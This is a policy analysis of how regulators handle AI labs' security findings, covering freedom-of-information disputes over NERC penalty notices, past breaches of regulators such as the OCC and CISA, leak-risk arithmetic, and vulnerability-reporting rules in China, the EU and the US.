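The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private body, writes and enforces standards for the US power grid under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Its cybersecurity standards include rules on background checks, staff training and prompt patching. When NERC finds that a company has broken one, it usually settles with the company and files a notice of penalty with FERC, which has 30 days to decide whether to review it. According to FERC's *Defendant's Corrected Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), NERC has typically filed 75 to 120 notices of all kinds at the end of each month.

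From July 2010 NERC replaced companies' names in its cybersecurity notices with "unidentified registered entity", though the notices still described what had gone wrong, how the company had fixed it and what it had paid. Power Magazine's *FERC, NERC Want to Disclose Names, Penalties for Cybersecurity Reliability Violations* records one early exception. In August 2011 NERC named the Southwestern Power Administration, a federal body, because the dispute was about whether FERC could fine federal bodies.

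In 2015, Congress created a category called critical electric infrastructure information and exempted it from FOIA. FERC already had a similar category for energy infrastructure and now handles the two together as Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII). The category mainly protects engineering information, detailed designs and weaknesses. A designation lasts up to five years, and FERC can renew it. People with a legitimate need can ask to see CEII if they sign a non-disclosure agreement.

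On 13 April 2018 Michael Mabee, who had two decades' experience of handling FOIA requests for the federal government, asked FERC to name a company that NERC had fined $2.7 million. FERC refused in May, Mabee appealed in June, and in August FERC identified the company as Pacific Gas and Electric. Mabee then sought the remaining names in three more requests, sent between December 2018 and August 2019, which covered 253 sets of proceedings and about 1,500 entities.

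Three utility trade groups objected strongly in February 2019, warning that anyone could combine a name with the published notice and other public facts, "no matter how seemingly innocuous" each was alone. This mosaic argument was unusually strong here because NERC had already published much of the information that could be combined. Mabee thought the danger imaginary. A later request, *FOIA Request* (Mabee, 2020), argued that a name without details of a repaired weakness gave an adversary nothing of value and that publicity would probably reduce future violations.

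FERC commissioner Glick (2019) wrote in *Commissioner Richard Glick Statement* that naming companies with many serious violations would make their managers take the standards more seriously. But he accepted that naming a company could expose its weaknesses when the notice contained so much detail, and he wanted to change the notices.

On 27 August 2019, FERC and NERC staff proposed that NERC publish the company's name, the standard it had broken and the fine, and keep everything else secret. The change would apply only to future penalty notices, so it wouldn't attach names to the detailed ones already online. This seems a sensible compromise, because it tells the public who broke the rules, which is what they most need to know, and withholds the details an attacker would most need.

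Industry groups opposed it anyway. The Joint Trade Associations (2019) argued against publishing names, and the Chamber of Commerce (2019) said that FOIA was a powerful tool for transparency but "should not be weaponized". On 23 September 2020, FERC announced that it would instead bar any public disclosure of information about these violations, because staff had concluded that the security risks outweighed the benefits of transparency (S&P Global, 2020). NERC now files the whole notice in confidence and asks FERC to treat it as CEII. The public gets less information about new violations than it did before Mabee asked for more about past ones.

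Mabee sued over the old cases on 15 November 2019, and in January 2020 a judge ordered FERC to process 10 to 15 sets of proceedings a month. FERC finished two years later. According to Mabee's *FOIA Lawsuit and CIP Violation Database*, FERC had released fewer than one in ten names by March 2024 (141 released and 1,349 refused). FERC told the court that it had assessed each entity separately, considering whether the company had finished its repairs and passed a later audit, how much time had gone by, whether the violation was technical or administrative, and how useful the name would be to an attacker. To withhold names, it relied on Exemption 3, through the CEII statute, and on the danger-to-life part of Exemption 7.

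These are sensible criteria, but FERC's results are hard to explain. *Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee* (Mabee, 2025) compares two notices that NERC filed on the same day in July 2010. Both concerned the same standard on staff checks and training, and NERC reported both violations as fixed. FERC named one company, Duke Energy, in 2019 and refused to name the other in 2021. Perhaps the second notice contained something more sensitive, but it is difficult to see how an attacker could use a training lapse that a company had fixed more than a decade earlier.

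Mabee also points out that NERC publishes a list of all 1,744 companies it regulates, with their functions, and calls this a better guide for terrorists than the names of old violators. The comparison is a little unfair, because the list doesn't show which companies had weak security. A stronger point is that FERC had said in 2016 that merely naming a facility didn't reveal CEII. FERC replied that a name released to one requester is available to everybody, including attackers. In January 2024 it gave the judge ten sample notices to read in private, but the judge had not ruled when Mabee filed the declaration a year later.

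Neither side seems to have tested its main claim. FERC could check whether naming companies led to more attacks by comparing attacks on those companies with attacks on the others, but the comparison would be skewed because FERC deliberately released the names it thought least dangerous. Nobody appears to have measured whether naming companies made them obey the standards.

The public now gets a general staff report. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* describes the edition of 20 October 2025, which drew lessons from non-public audits. It found that most of the companies' procedures met the requirements, although some risks remained. FERC has since issued a 2026 edition. Such a report can help other utilities improve, but customers can't tell from it whether their own supplier performed badly.

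NERC caused much of the trouble by publishing details without names for years, so that releasing a name later would reveal whom the details described. An AI regulator should decide before its first publication whether to name labs or describe their weaknesses, because changing course later could make the earlier documents dangerous.

### Access laws in Europe and Britain

EU Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to documents that the European Commission holds, including those it receives from companies. It covers the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Commission must refuse a request if disclosure would undermine public security, defence or international relations, however much the public might benefit. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, or the purpose of an inspection, investigation or audit, unless there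 is "an overriding public interest" in disclosure.

The Commission doesn't always have to assess each requested document individually. In Commission v Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau (2010), the EU's highest court let it presume that all documents in its files on state aid to companies were confidential, and later rulings extended the presumption to other investigations. A requester can challenge the presumption, but a general appeal to openness rarely succeeds. The Commission might well seek a similar presumption for AI security files, citing the AI Act's confidentiality duties.

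The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has absolute and qualified exemptions. Under a qualified exemption, officials may withhold information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs that in disclosure, so they must release it if the two are equal. The qualified exemptions include national security, commercial interests and the prevention of crime, any of which might cover the results of a lab's penetration test.

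The AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the act applies to it. But information that came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, is absolutely exempt, so the same finding could have stronger protection if it reached the institute through GCHQ. Information that a lab gave in confidence is also absolutely exempt if disclosing it would be an actionable breach of confidence. The public interest still matters in that case, because it is a defence to such a claim.

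| Law | First decision due | After a refusal | Does the benefit to the public count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US FOIA** | 20 working days | Internal appeal, then federal court | Not under the exemptions most likely to cover an audit |
| **California Public Records Act** | 10 days | State court | Yes, under the catch-all exemption |
| **EU Regulation 1049/2001** | 15 working days | Second request to the Commission, then the EU's General Court or the Ombudsman | Yes for commercial interests and audits, no for public security |
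| **UK Freedom of Information Act** | 20 working days | Internal review, then the Information Commissioner and a tribunal | Yes for most exemptions; no for information from intelligence agencies |

The last column matters most for structural weaknesses. Suppose a lab promised three years ago to reduce the number of researchers who can copy its weights, and 400 of them still can. In Britain, a journalist could argue that the public should know about the broken promise, and that argument would get stronger each year. Under FOIA's Exemption 4, an American official would consider only whether the information is confidential and whether its release would harm the lab. The delay would, if anything, help the lab's case for withholding the finding, because the weakness would still be open.

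### Blanket exemptions or case-by-case decisions

A blanket exemption assures a company, before it hands over a report, that no official can later decide to publish it. This matters most where sharing is voluntary, because a lab that fears publication can keep its findings to itself. It also helps somewhat where the law compels disclosure. The lab can't refuse to submit an audit in that case, but its lawyers can press the auditor to write vaguely, which makes the audit less useful to the regulator.

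A blanket rule also takes less work to apply. FERC spent about three years going through Mabee's requests, and each decision risked releasing the wrong name. An AI regulator with a small security staff might prefer to have them examine labs rather than review requests.

American labs would gain less from a blanket exemption than this suggests, because Argus Leader already protects most of what they submit. The exemption would mainly add protection for what officials discover themselves and let agencies withhold information without showing harm. Protecting officials' discoveries would close a real gap, since a government tester's description of Heron is as dangerous as a private tester's. Removing the need to show harm would mostly help agencies withhold information that is no longer dangerous.

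A blanket exemption can keep the public from learning about matters that have little to do with security. Mabee lists four cases in which NERC's notices combined cybersecurity violations with failures to keep trees away from power lines. NERC normally publishes tree violations with the company's name, but FERC withheld the names in these cases. Secrecy can also hide a regulator's own failures, such as accepting a company's word that it has fixed a problem.

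Requiring officials to consider the public interest doesn't necessarily solve this. After Milner, Congress let the Pentagon withhold information about weaknesses in its critical infrastructure if it states in writing that the public interest in disclosure doesn't outweigh the reasons for secrecy. In one case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the Pentagon withheld all of the approximately 5,000 pages of relevant records it had found, and in court it relied on this statute alone.

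Congress could instead make the exemption automatic for a short list of details, such as the names and locations of systems, the steps to reproduce an attack and gaps in monitoring. Ordinary FOIA would still apply to the number of findings, their dates and whether the lab had met its deadlines. The protection should also expire unless an official gives a specific reason to extend it. CEII, by contrast, stays secret after its five-year limit until an official decides to release it.

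## What has happened when hackers broke into regulators?

Hackers have broken into several regulators, and at one US banking agency they read staff email for about twenty months. Nobody has publicly proved that any of these hackers obtained a company's list of security weaknesses, but it remains possible in the two best-documented cases.

### Twenty months in the Comptroller's email

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, supervises national banks. On 11 February 2025, Microsoft warned the OCC that someone was using a service account, meant for software rather than a person, to open staff mailboxes. The logins came through a commercial service that hides a user's location. The account had administrator privileges, so whoever controlled it could read other people's mail. The OCC confirmed the intrusion the next day and disabled the account. It has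 not publicly explained how the intruders gained control of the account.

Most of what outsiders know about the scale of the breach comes from a draft letter to Congress that Bloomberg obtained. CyberScoop, citing Bloomberg, puts the total at over 150,000 emails from 103 bank regulators, including senior deputy comptrollers and supervisors of international banks.

Versions of Bloomberg's story differ on when the access began. The one in Claims Journal (2025) gives June 2023. The one in Fortune (2025) gives May 2023 and attributes the date to the draft letter, so May is better supported. CyberScoop reported that the emails "date back to May 2023", which could mean that the intruders arrived then or only that they read messages that old. The OCC told banks in April 2025 that it had established the dates, but it didn't give them. With either start date, the intruders stayed about five times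 as long as the median in Mandiant's espionage cases.

The OCC confirmed that the intruders had reached highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, but it has not confirmed that they reached banks' own security assessments. PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks* reports only that the emails "may contain" vulnerability assessments and details of banks' cyber defences. That seems quite likely, because regulators often ask for vulnerability lists and penetration-test results, and banks have sent them through regulators' portals or by protected email, according to SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), a framework from a financial-industry trade group. Password-protecting an attachment does not help if the intruder can find the password in the same mailbox.

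CyberScoop describes the incident as theft, while the OCC calls it unauthorised access. The difference matters little for a security finding, because someone who reads that a backup server still has its factory password doesn't need to download the file.

No government has publicly named the attacker. The long, quiet intrusion and the seniority of the victims suggest espionage, but the OCC also had to search criminal marketplaces for the data. American Banker's *OCC unsure if hacked bank data was sold on dark web* reports that the agency didn't know whether anyone had sold it.

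The agency was slow to tell the banks. On 26 February the OCC (2025) announced that the incident affected "a limited number" of email accounts and that there was no indication of impact on the financial sector. On 8 April it told Congress that this was a major incident. Many banks did not know about the breach until the press coverage that followed, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by S&P Global. Rodney Hood, the acting comptroller, wrote to the banks on 14 April, two months after the discovery. During that time, a bank whose weaknesses were described in those emails had no reason to hurry its repairs.

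Hood blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". In the OCC's April announcement, he also promised accountability for "any missed internal findings that led to the unauthorized access". The agency's own reviewers may therefore have recorded the weakness before the hackers used it.

### The banks stop sending files

JPMorgan Chase and BNY responded by pausing electronic information-sharing with the OCC, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). Reports about Bank of America conflict. Banking Dive relays a Wall Street Journal report that it had paused too, but *Major U.S. banks pause data sharing with this federal bureau* (Bursztynsky) cites a Bloomberg report that it was moving to electronic channels it considered more secure. Other banks continued sharing information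 as before.

The banks worried about their own networks as well as their secrets. Someone who has read two years of correspondence between a bank and its examiner can convincingly impersonate that examiner in an email with a malicious attachment. The stolen emails may also describe which of the bank's defences are weak.

Banks can't refuse supervision, but these banks showed that they can make it slower and more awkward. An AI lab that shares findings with the Commerce Department under a voluntary agreement could stop sharing them.

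The OCC reset every password and key in its Microsoft system, tightened the settings and began supervising the contractor that managed its email more closely. It also asked the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike to examine BankNet and the file-transfer system that many banks use to submit documents, according to its letter to bank chief executives.

On 16 July 2026, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC, which share the supervision of US banks, made a broader change in their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026). They now list detailed penetration-test results and technical details of specific control weaknesses among the documents they may treat as highly sensitive. When a bank points out such documents, its examiners consider ways to avoid collecting and storing them, such as reading them on the bank's premises. Examiners can still take a copy for the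 record with their superiors' approval.

The agencies also promised to warn banks of a breach within 72 hours, but that period starts only once an agency has good reason to believe that a breach has occurred and has determined which banks it affects. Determining which banks are affected can take weeks. In April 2025 the OCC was still working through the emails to find out what was in them.

SIFMA would go further than the regulators and keep penetration-test results inside the bank. It rightly warns that every extra copy adds risk, but its members also benefit from telling supervisors less. In the same document, SIFMA argues that the harm from leaked plans for replacing senior executives outweighs any examiner's need to see them, which has little to do with hackers.

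### The chemical plants' security plans

A second US breach involved records more like those in an AI lab's audit. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a website, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, where chemical plants submitted assessments of their own vulnerabilities and plans describing their alarms, barriers and computer defences. The site also held surveys of which dangerous chemicals each plant kept and how it stored them, and personal data on 506,191 people the plants had submitted for terrorism checks.

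The intruders got in through an Ivanti Connect Secure device, which lets staff reach a private network from outside. Hackers were already exploiting new flaws in these devices around the world. On 19 January 2024 CISA ordered all federal civilian agencies to protect theirs, and four days later the intruders broke into CISA's own device. CISA says it had complied quickly with the order. A security researcher and a supplier alerted it on 25 and 26 January, and it took the system offline on the 26th.

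CISA (2024) told the plants in June that the intrusion had lasted from 23 to 26 January. The intruder had installed a web shell, a small program that accepts commands over the internet, and used it several times over two days. An earlier notice to Congress put the first signs of compromise at around 25 January, but CISA was still investigating at the time of that notice, so the June dates are probably more reliable.

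CISA found no evidence that the intruder had gone beyond the Ivanti device or copied any data. It had encrypted everything in the tool with AES-256, a standard cipher that nobody is known to have broken, and it told the plants that the keys were "hidden from the type of access the threat actor had". But according to the notice to Congress, which Grassley (2025) published with a letter to CISA, copies of the keys were inside the same computing environment. CISA believed that the system's design hid them from the intruder. The encryption therefore probably protected the data, but only because the intruder didn't get deeper into the system.

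The lack of evidence is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the tool was old and kept poor records of what happened inside it. According to the notice, CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". "We hope that our security measures worked," Kelly Murray, the CISA official in charge of chemical security, said in a webinar covered by The Washington Times (2024). "We have no evidence to state that they did not."

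Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, first asked CISA about the breach in July 2024. In March 2025 he complained that its reply had ignored four of his questions and only partly answered three others. He still wanted to know when CISA had discovered the Ivanti flaws, how many of its systems used Ivanti products, what the investigators had found, and whether anyone had taken the personal data. In June 2026 Grassley (2026) described the breach as an attack that had "released" critical information about infrastructure, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

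The notice to Congress also suggested that much of the information in the tool, apart from the personal data, might be publicly available. That is hard to reconcile with the special legal category that protected the information. Even if scattered websites revealed most of a plant's layout, the tool combined that with the plant's own account of its weak points.

CISA waited nearly five months to write to the plants, and its letter recommended little beyond resetting reused passwords and continuing normal security work. A plant can't easily do more, because moving a chlorine tank or redesigning a fence takes years.

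CISA's record also matters to AI labs because it will receive incident reports under CIRCIA, the reporting law for critical infrastructure. In May 2026 the press reported that a CISA contractor had left passwords and cloud keys in a public folder called "Private-CISA" on the code-sharing site GitHub. Some keys reportedly still worked 48 hours after the folder came down. CISA said it had no indication that anyone had compromised sensitive data.

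### Spies in Washington and The Hague

Treasury itself suffered a separate breach in December 2024. The intruders got in through remote-support software from a supplier, BeyondTrust, according to The Stack. They had stolen a key that let them control staff computers and read unclassified documents. Treasury blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, and China denied it. In January 2025, CNN cited unnamed officials who said the intruders had reached the office that supports the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The committee decides whether foreign purchases of American companies threaten national security.

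If CNN's report is right, this case is an especially close parallel to a lab's audit. Companies give the committee confidential details about their owners and technology, and its files also show what US officials fear a foreign buyer might do. China would learn a lot from those files without hacking any of the companies.

The plainest case of espionage was a failed attempt. On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The boot of their hire car, parked next to the building, held an antenna and equipment for breaking into the building's Wi-Fi. The organisation had just confirmed the identity of the nerve agent used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, and was about to investigate a suspected chemical attack in Syria.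 The Netherlands expelled the men and, in October, published the evidence, while Russia said their visit was routine.

An attacker willing to send four officers to a car park doesn't need the target's files to be reachable from the internet. A regulator that holds AI labs' findings would have to protect its building and wireless network too.

### Breaches in 2026

In June 2026 hackers broke into the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which US state insurance regulators share data. SC Media's *NAIC confirms cyberattack after ShinyHunters claims 3.1TB data theft* (2026) reports that ShinyHunters, a criminal group, used a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft software against more than 100 organisations from 27 May. Oracle released a patch on 10 June. The intruder entered NAIC's systems the next day, according to NAIC's account, summarised by InsureReinsure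 (2026).

The association initially described most of the stolen data as public reports, ratings data and old technical files. ShinyHunters claimed to have personal information too, and published what it had taken, which suggests that nobody paid a ransom. At least some of the data was confidential. On 26 June the association told the rating agency KBRA (2026) that the intruder had exported KBRA's unpublished ratings.

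As with the banks, some data suppliers, in this case several rating agencies, paused their feeds. The NAIC then had to stop issuing some of the risk ratings that insurers use to calculate how much capital they need (NAIC, 2026). A breach can therefore interrupt a regulator's ordinary work even if the stolen data does little harm.

The European Commission, whose AI Office is due to receive unredacted security information from AI developers, has disclosed three security incidents this year. The January incident came through software from Ivanti, whose products intruders also used to enter CISA. In March, attackers used a stolen key to enter the Commission's cloud systems. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team, traced the theft to a tampered version of Trivy, a tool programmers use to look for vulnerabilities.

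The first signs of the most recent attack, on the European Commission, appeared on 22 October. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) relays reports that the attackers used ARTEX, a free program that directs commercial AI models to find and exploit flaws, and that they disrupted payroll and other staff services for more than ten days. The Commission later confirmed that they had taken names and email addresses from a training website, according to ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026). Neither account mentions the AI Office's files, and the investigation was still open in late November.

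The Commission kept quiet about the attack for four weeks. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, argued that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. Labs give the same reason for withholding details of their own security, and it is a reasonable one for a delay of a few weeks. But a regulator can warn the companies whose data it holds without telling the public how its defences work.

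| Breach | What is established | What remains possible | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OCC, 2023–2025** | Intruders read confidential information about banks' finances | They also read banks' security assessments | Probably espionage |
| **CISA chemical tool, January 2024** | Intruders controlled a remote-access device | They read plants' security plans | Unclear, though their methods resembled those of state hackers |
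| **Treasury, December 2024** | Intruders read unclassified documents | They took files on foreign investment, as the press reported | Espionage |
| **Chemical weapons inspectorate, 2018** | Russian officers tried to enter the Wi-Fi network | No known theft in this attempt | Espionage |
| **NAIC, June 2026** | Criminals copied unpublished ratings | They took personal data, as they claim | Extortion |
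| **European Commission, October 2026** | Attackers took names and email addresses | They took more | Unknown |

Distinguishing espionage from opportunism isn't always useful. Whoever entered CISA's device may have been trying every Ivanti customer they could find, with no interest in chemicals. But an opportunist who happens to find a description of how to reach a lab's model weights can sell it to a state that wants the weights.

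### Why one regulator's file is a richer target

Suppose that each organisation holding a lab's full report has a 2% chance of losing it to hackers in any year, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one copy leaks is:

**1 − 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of organisations holding a copy**

The 2% figure is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. The largest number below is for the broad reading of the FRONTIER Act, in which state attorneys general could receive unredacted assessments.

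| Who holds the report | Copies | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | 1 | 2.0% |
| The lab, its outside assessor and the Commerce Department | 3 | 5.9% |
| The same three and ten states | 13 | 23.1% |
| The same three and thirty states | 33 | 48.7% |

The offices' risks aren't independent, because many offices buy the same software. One flaw in an Ivanti device could expose several copies in the same week. If each office's risk stays the same, this overlap makes a leak somewhere a little less likely than the formula suggests, but more likely to involve several offices at once.

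When a regulator supervises five labs, holding copies of their reports raises the chance that all five leak in the same year far more than it raises the expected number lost. If each lab keeps only its own report, the chance that all five leak in the same year is about 3 in a billion. If the regulator also holds copies, a single break-in there exposes all five, and the chance rises to about 2%. The expected number of reports lost each year only doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2.

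An attacker also gets more for the same effort by breaking into the regulator. If breaking into any one of these organisations costs $10 million, an attacker would spend $50 million to collect the reports from five labs, but only $10 million to get all five from the regulator. A thief who wants a leading AI model may need only one lab's weights, so the regulator's collection is useful mainly for finding out which lab is easiest to break into.

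A regulator that holds such a collection will therefore attract attackers who wouldn't have bothered with a single lab's file. If this raises the regulator's own risk of a leak to 6%, the chance that at least one of the three copies leaks rises from 5.9% to 9.7%.

The 2% figure also overstates the danger of the lab's own copy, because someone who steals it from the lab has already broken in and could learn much of its contents by looking around. Someone who steals the regulator's copy learns the same things without touching the lab's network, so the lab gets no warning.

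Giving a regulator a copy can still be acceptable, because how well an office guards a copy can matter more than how many copies exist. If the regulator could reduce its yearly chance of a leak to 0.2%, perhaps by keeping the report on an isolated machine, adding its copy to the lab's would raise the overall chance only from 2% to about 2.2%.

### Which protections worked

Encryption probably protected the chemical plants' files, but it works only while the attacker can't get the key. CISA should have kept every copy of its keys on a separate system. Encrypting whole mailboxes would have done little to protect the OCC's email, because an email system decrypts messages for any account with permission to read them, and the intruders controlled such an account. A report needs its own encryption, with a key that the email administrators don't have.

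Better still, the report should never enter an email system. Mandiant and CrowdStrike found no sign that the OCC's intruders had moved from email into its other systems, so a document that a bank uploaded to BankNet was probably safe if no examiner then emailed it. The extra review of BankNet was still under way when the OCC reported this, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Rules about email also have to cover what officials write themselves. If an examiner reads about the imaginary server Heron on a secure machine and then emails a colleague that "the backup box still has its factory password", that email is another copy of the finding.

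No case directly tests short retention, but the chemical tool shows what happens without it. Six months after the chemical security programme lapsed, the tool still held submissions dating back to 2007, and CISA had to warn companies about documents it no longer had a programme for. Federal agencies can delete records only under an approved schedule, so a law on AI audits should set the deletion deadline itself. SIFMA recommends agreeing in writing, before any transfer, how long the regulator will keep the data and how it will destroy it.

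Deleting old files works best against brief intrusions. If CISA had kept files for only 90 days, an intruder with two days of access could have reached at most three months of submissions. The OCC's intruders could have read each message as it arrived, so a 90-day limit would have kept only the older ones from them.

The OCC had email logs going back to 2022, so it could work out which messages the intruders had opened. CISA had to warn everyone because it couldn't tell what had been opened. If a regulator's logs show which audit findings leaked, the lab can fix those weaknesses first.

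A regulator that deletes reports should still keep a list of what it received and whom to contact. CISA had never collected contact details for the half-million people whose data was at risk. That was good privacy practice, but it meant CISA had to ask the chemical plants to warn them.

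## Could a government exploit the weaknesses reported to it?

A government's spies don't need to break into its own regulator to get the weaknesses reported there. China requires companies to report software flaws to a ministry, and those reports can reach an office of its main civilian intelligence service. The evidence that Chinese spies use the reports is substantial but circumstantial. A finding about one AI lab would give access to far fewer systems than a flaw in popular software, but a foreign government that wanted the lab's model would have little reason not to use the finding.

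### China's 48-hour rule

Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies that provide "network products", which include hardware and software, to report any security flaw in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The maximum fine for refusing to comply is 500,000 yuan, about $70,000 (Duan and Xie, 2021, *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*).

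According to Duan and Xie, independent researchers are only encouraged to report. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, by the US security company Recorded Future, makes the duty sound broader by saying that the rules cover all discovered vulnerabilities. Most flaws found in China probably reach the ministry anyway, because researchers may not tell anyone abroad about an unpublished flaw except the product's maker, and the maker must then tell the ministry.

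Under China's rules, a company that only runs a network has to repair its weaknesses but doesn't have to report them. A Chinese AI lab could therefore fix Heron, the imaginary backup server with the factory password, without reporting it. The rules show what a government might do with flaws in products, but they are only indirect evidence about security audits.

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, traced where the reports go in China. The industry ministry must share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national team that responds to cyberattacks. CNCERT/CC gives partner organisations access to its own database. One partner is the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, the intelligence service. Another is Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American health insurer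 Anthem.

The intelligence service also runs a separate database, which 151 security companies have joined. Members must supply a quota of flaws each year. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the quotas that the service receives at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. That figure assumes every company meets its quota, and it isn't evidence about the 48-hour rule, because these companies chose to join.

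### What the evidence proves

Cary and Del Rosso use published rules and membership lists to prove that the intelligence service has access to reports. They infer that reported flaws reach hacking teams, arguing that organisations with hackers to equip "would be negligent" if they ignored the reports, but they don't trace any single flaw from a company's report to a hacking team. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, states as fact that the service exploits flaws submitted to the government.

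The best evidence of actual use is older than the rules. Moriuchi and Ladd (2017) of Recorded Future studied publication dates in the intelligence service's database and concluded that the service probably assessed serious flaws for use in spying before publishing them. Cary and Del Rosso say the service responded by wiping the site's historical data, which adds to the suspicion.

They also found that CNCERT/CC used to publish a few hundred flaws a year in its database for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations, but published ten in 2022. If the ministry were passing reports to the manufacturers, the manufacturers would fix the flaws and the database would list them. One foreign company that complied with the rules said it got no reports about its own products in return. The ministry may be saving flaws for hackers, or it may be bad at forwarding reports.

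Microsoft's evidence is weaker than the headlines suggested. In November 2022 it reported that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-day flaws, and said this "likely reflects" the first full year of China's reporting rules. It said only that the rules "might enable" officials to stockpile flaws, according to The Record's *Microsoft accuses China of abusing vulnerability disclosure requirements*. Cimpanu (2022), in *Microsoft says Chinese APTs used the most zero-days last year*, was unconvinced, noting that the products Microsoft listed had a long history of serious flaws and that Chinese agencies could easily buy new ones from contractors. At least one of Microsoft's five examples doesn't fit its theory, because SolarWinds patched that flaw in July 2021, before the rules took effect.

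The numbers have since fallen. Recorded Future counted twelve zero-days used by Chinese groups in 2023, five in 2024 and ten in part of 2025. The company suggests that China may be saving its best flaws for a crisis. That may be right, but no count could disprove the theory that spies exploit the reports if a rise is taken as evidence of use and a fall as evidence of hoarding. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that global totals also fell and partly recovered, from 100 to 78 to 90. Chinese groups remained the most prolific state users of zero-days in 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

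On 24 November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba told the Apache Software Foundation about a very dangerous flaw in Log4j, a free program built into thousands of others. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) found no evidence that Chinese state hackers had used the flaw before it became public on 9 December. China told the board that Alibaba had notified the ministry only on 13 December. If that is true, the ministry had no head start to exploit, so the case doesn't show whether a government would exploit flaws reported to it.

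Microsoft gives security companies early details of flaws so that they can prepare defences. In 2025 it sent them warnings about a flaw in its SharePoint software on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and attacks began on 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked the warning. Without waiting for proof, it restricted early warnings to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to their governments, as Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported. Microsoft now gives those companies general information, without sample attack code, six hours before it releases its patches. Experienced partners without such a reporting duty can get guidance five days ahead.

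### Europe's 24-hour rule and its critics

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital parts. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are already exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of finding out, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. They must also report severe security incidents.

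Europe's reporting duty is much narrower than China's because it applies only once somebody is using the flaw. A spy agency gains less from a flaw that an attacker has already started to expose by using it, but it can still gain something because most potential victims won't have a patch yet.

In October 2023, while legislators were negotiating the act, dozens of security experts from organisations including Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation signed an open letter against the 24-hour duty. They warned that dozens of government agencies would have a live list of unfixed flaws and could use it for spying or lose it to hackers. They also feared that researchers would stop telling companies about flaws if every report might reach a government. The signatories wanted the duty removed. Failing that, they asked for a ban on using reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack, and for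 a deadline that started only when a fix was available.

Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline and adopted neither of those alternatives, but they limited what early reports must contain. The first report can be little more than an alert, and the second describes the flaw and the attack in general terms. Legislators also allowed delays in passing reports on. Negotiators were already discussing some of these changes, so the letter was not solely responsible for them.

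A manufacturer now files one report on a shared platform. It goes to the cyber-response team of one member state, usually where the company has its main EU base, and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team then forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. The team can delay forwarding it in "particularly exceptional circumstances", such as when wider sharing would create a serious risk. If the manufacturer invokes those circumstances in its 72-hour notification, ENISA initially sees only part of the notification, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The first national team still receives all of it, so the delay doesn't help a company that distrusts that team's government.

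The platform opened on time, but six days before the deadline it had no published web address, according to ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication. In mid-October it was still available only in English, companies had to type reports in by hand, and it couldn't take voluntary reports. Its clock sometimes marked a notification as overdue before the 72 hours had passed. ENISA tells manufacturers to file later if the platform is down, though they may contact their national team directly in the meantime.

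These are the problems of a new website, and they provide little evidence about whether governments misuse reports. ENISA's October guidance gives no figures for how many reports have arrived or how often a national team has delayed one. ENISA's first report on trends isn't due until 2028.

### How the United States decides what to keep

American agencies also find and buy flaws. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a board drawn from ten departments and agencies. Members weigh the flaw's usefulness to spies against the number of Americans and American companies it leaves exposed, and vote if they can't agree. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the government tells the product's maker, ideally within seven working days. If they keep it secret, they review it again the following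 year.

The charter favours disclosure, but outsiders can hardly check the results. The government said it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten that the board had earlier chosen to keep secret. It didn't say how many it was still keeping secret.

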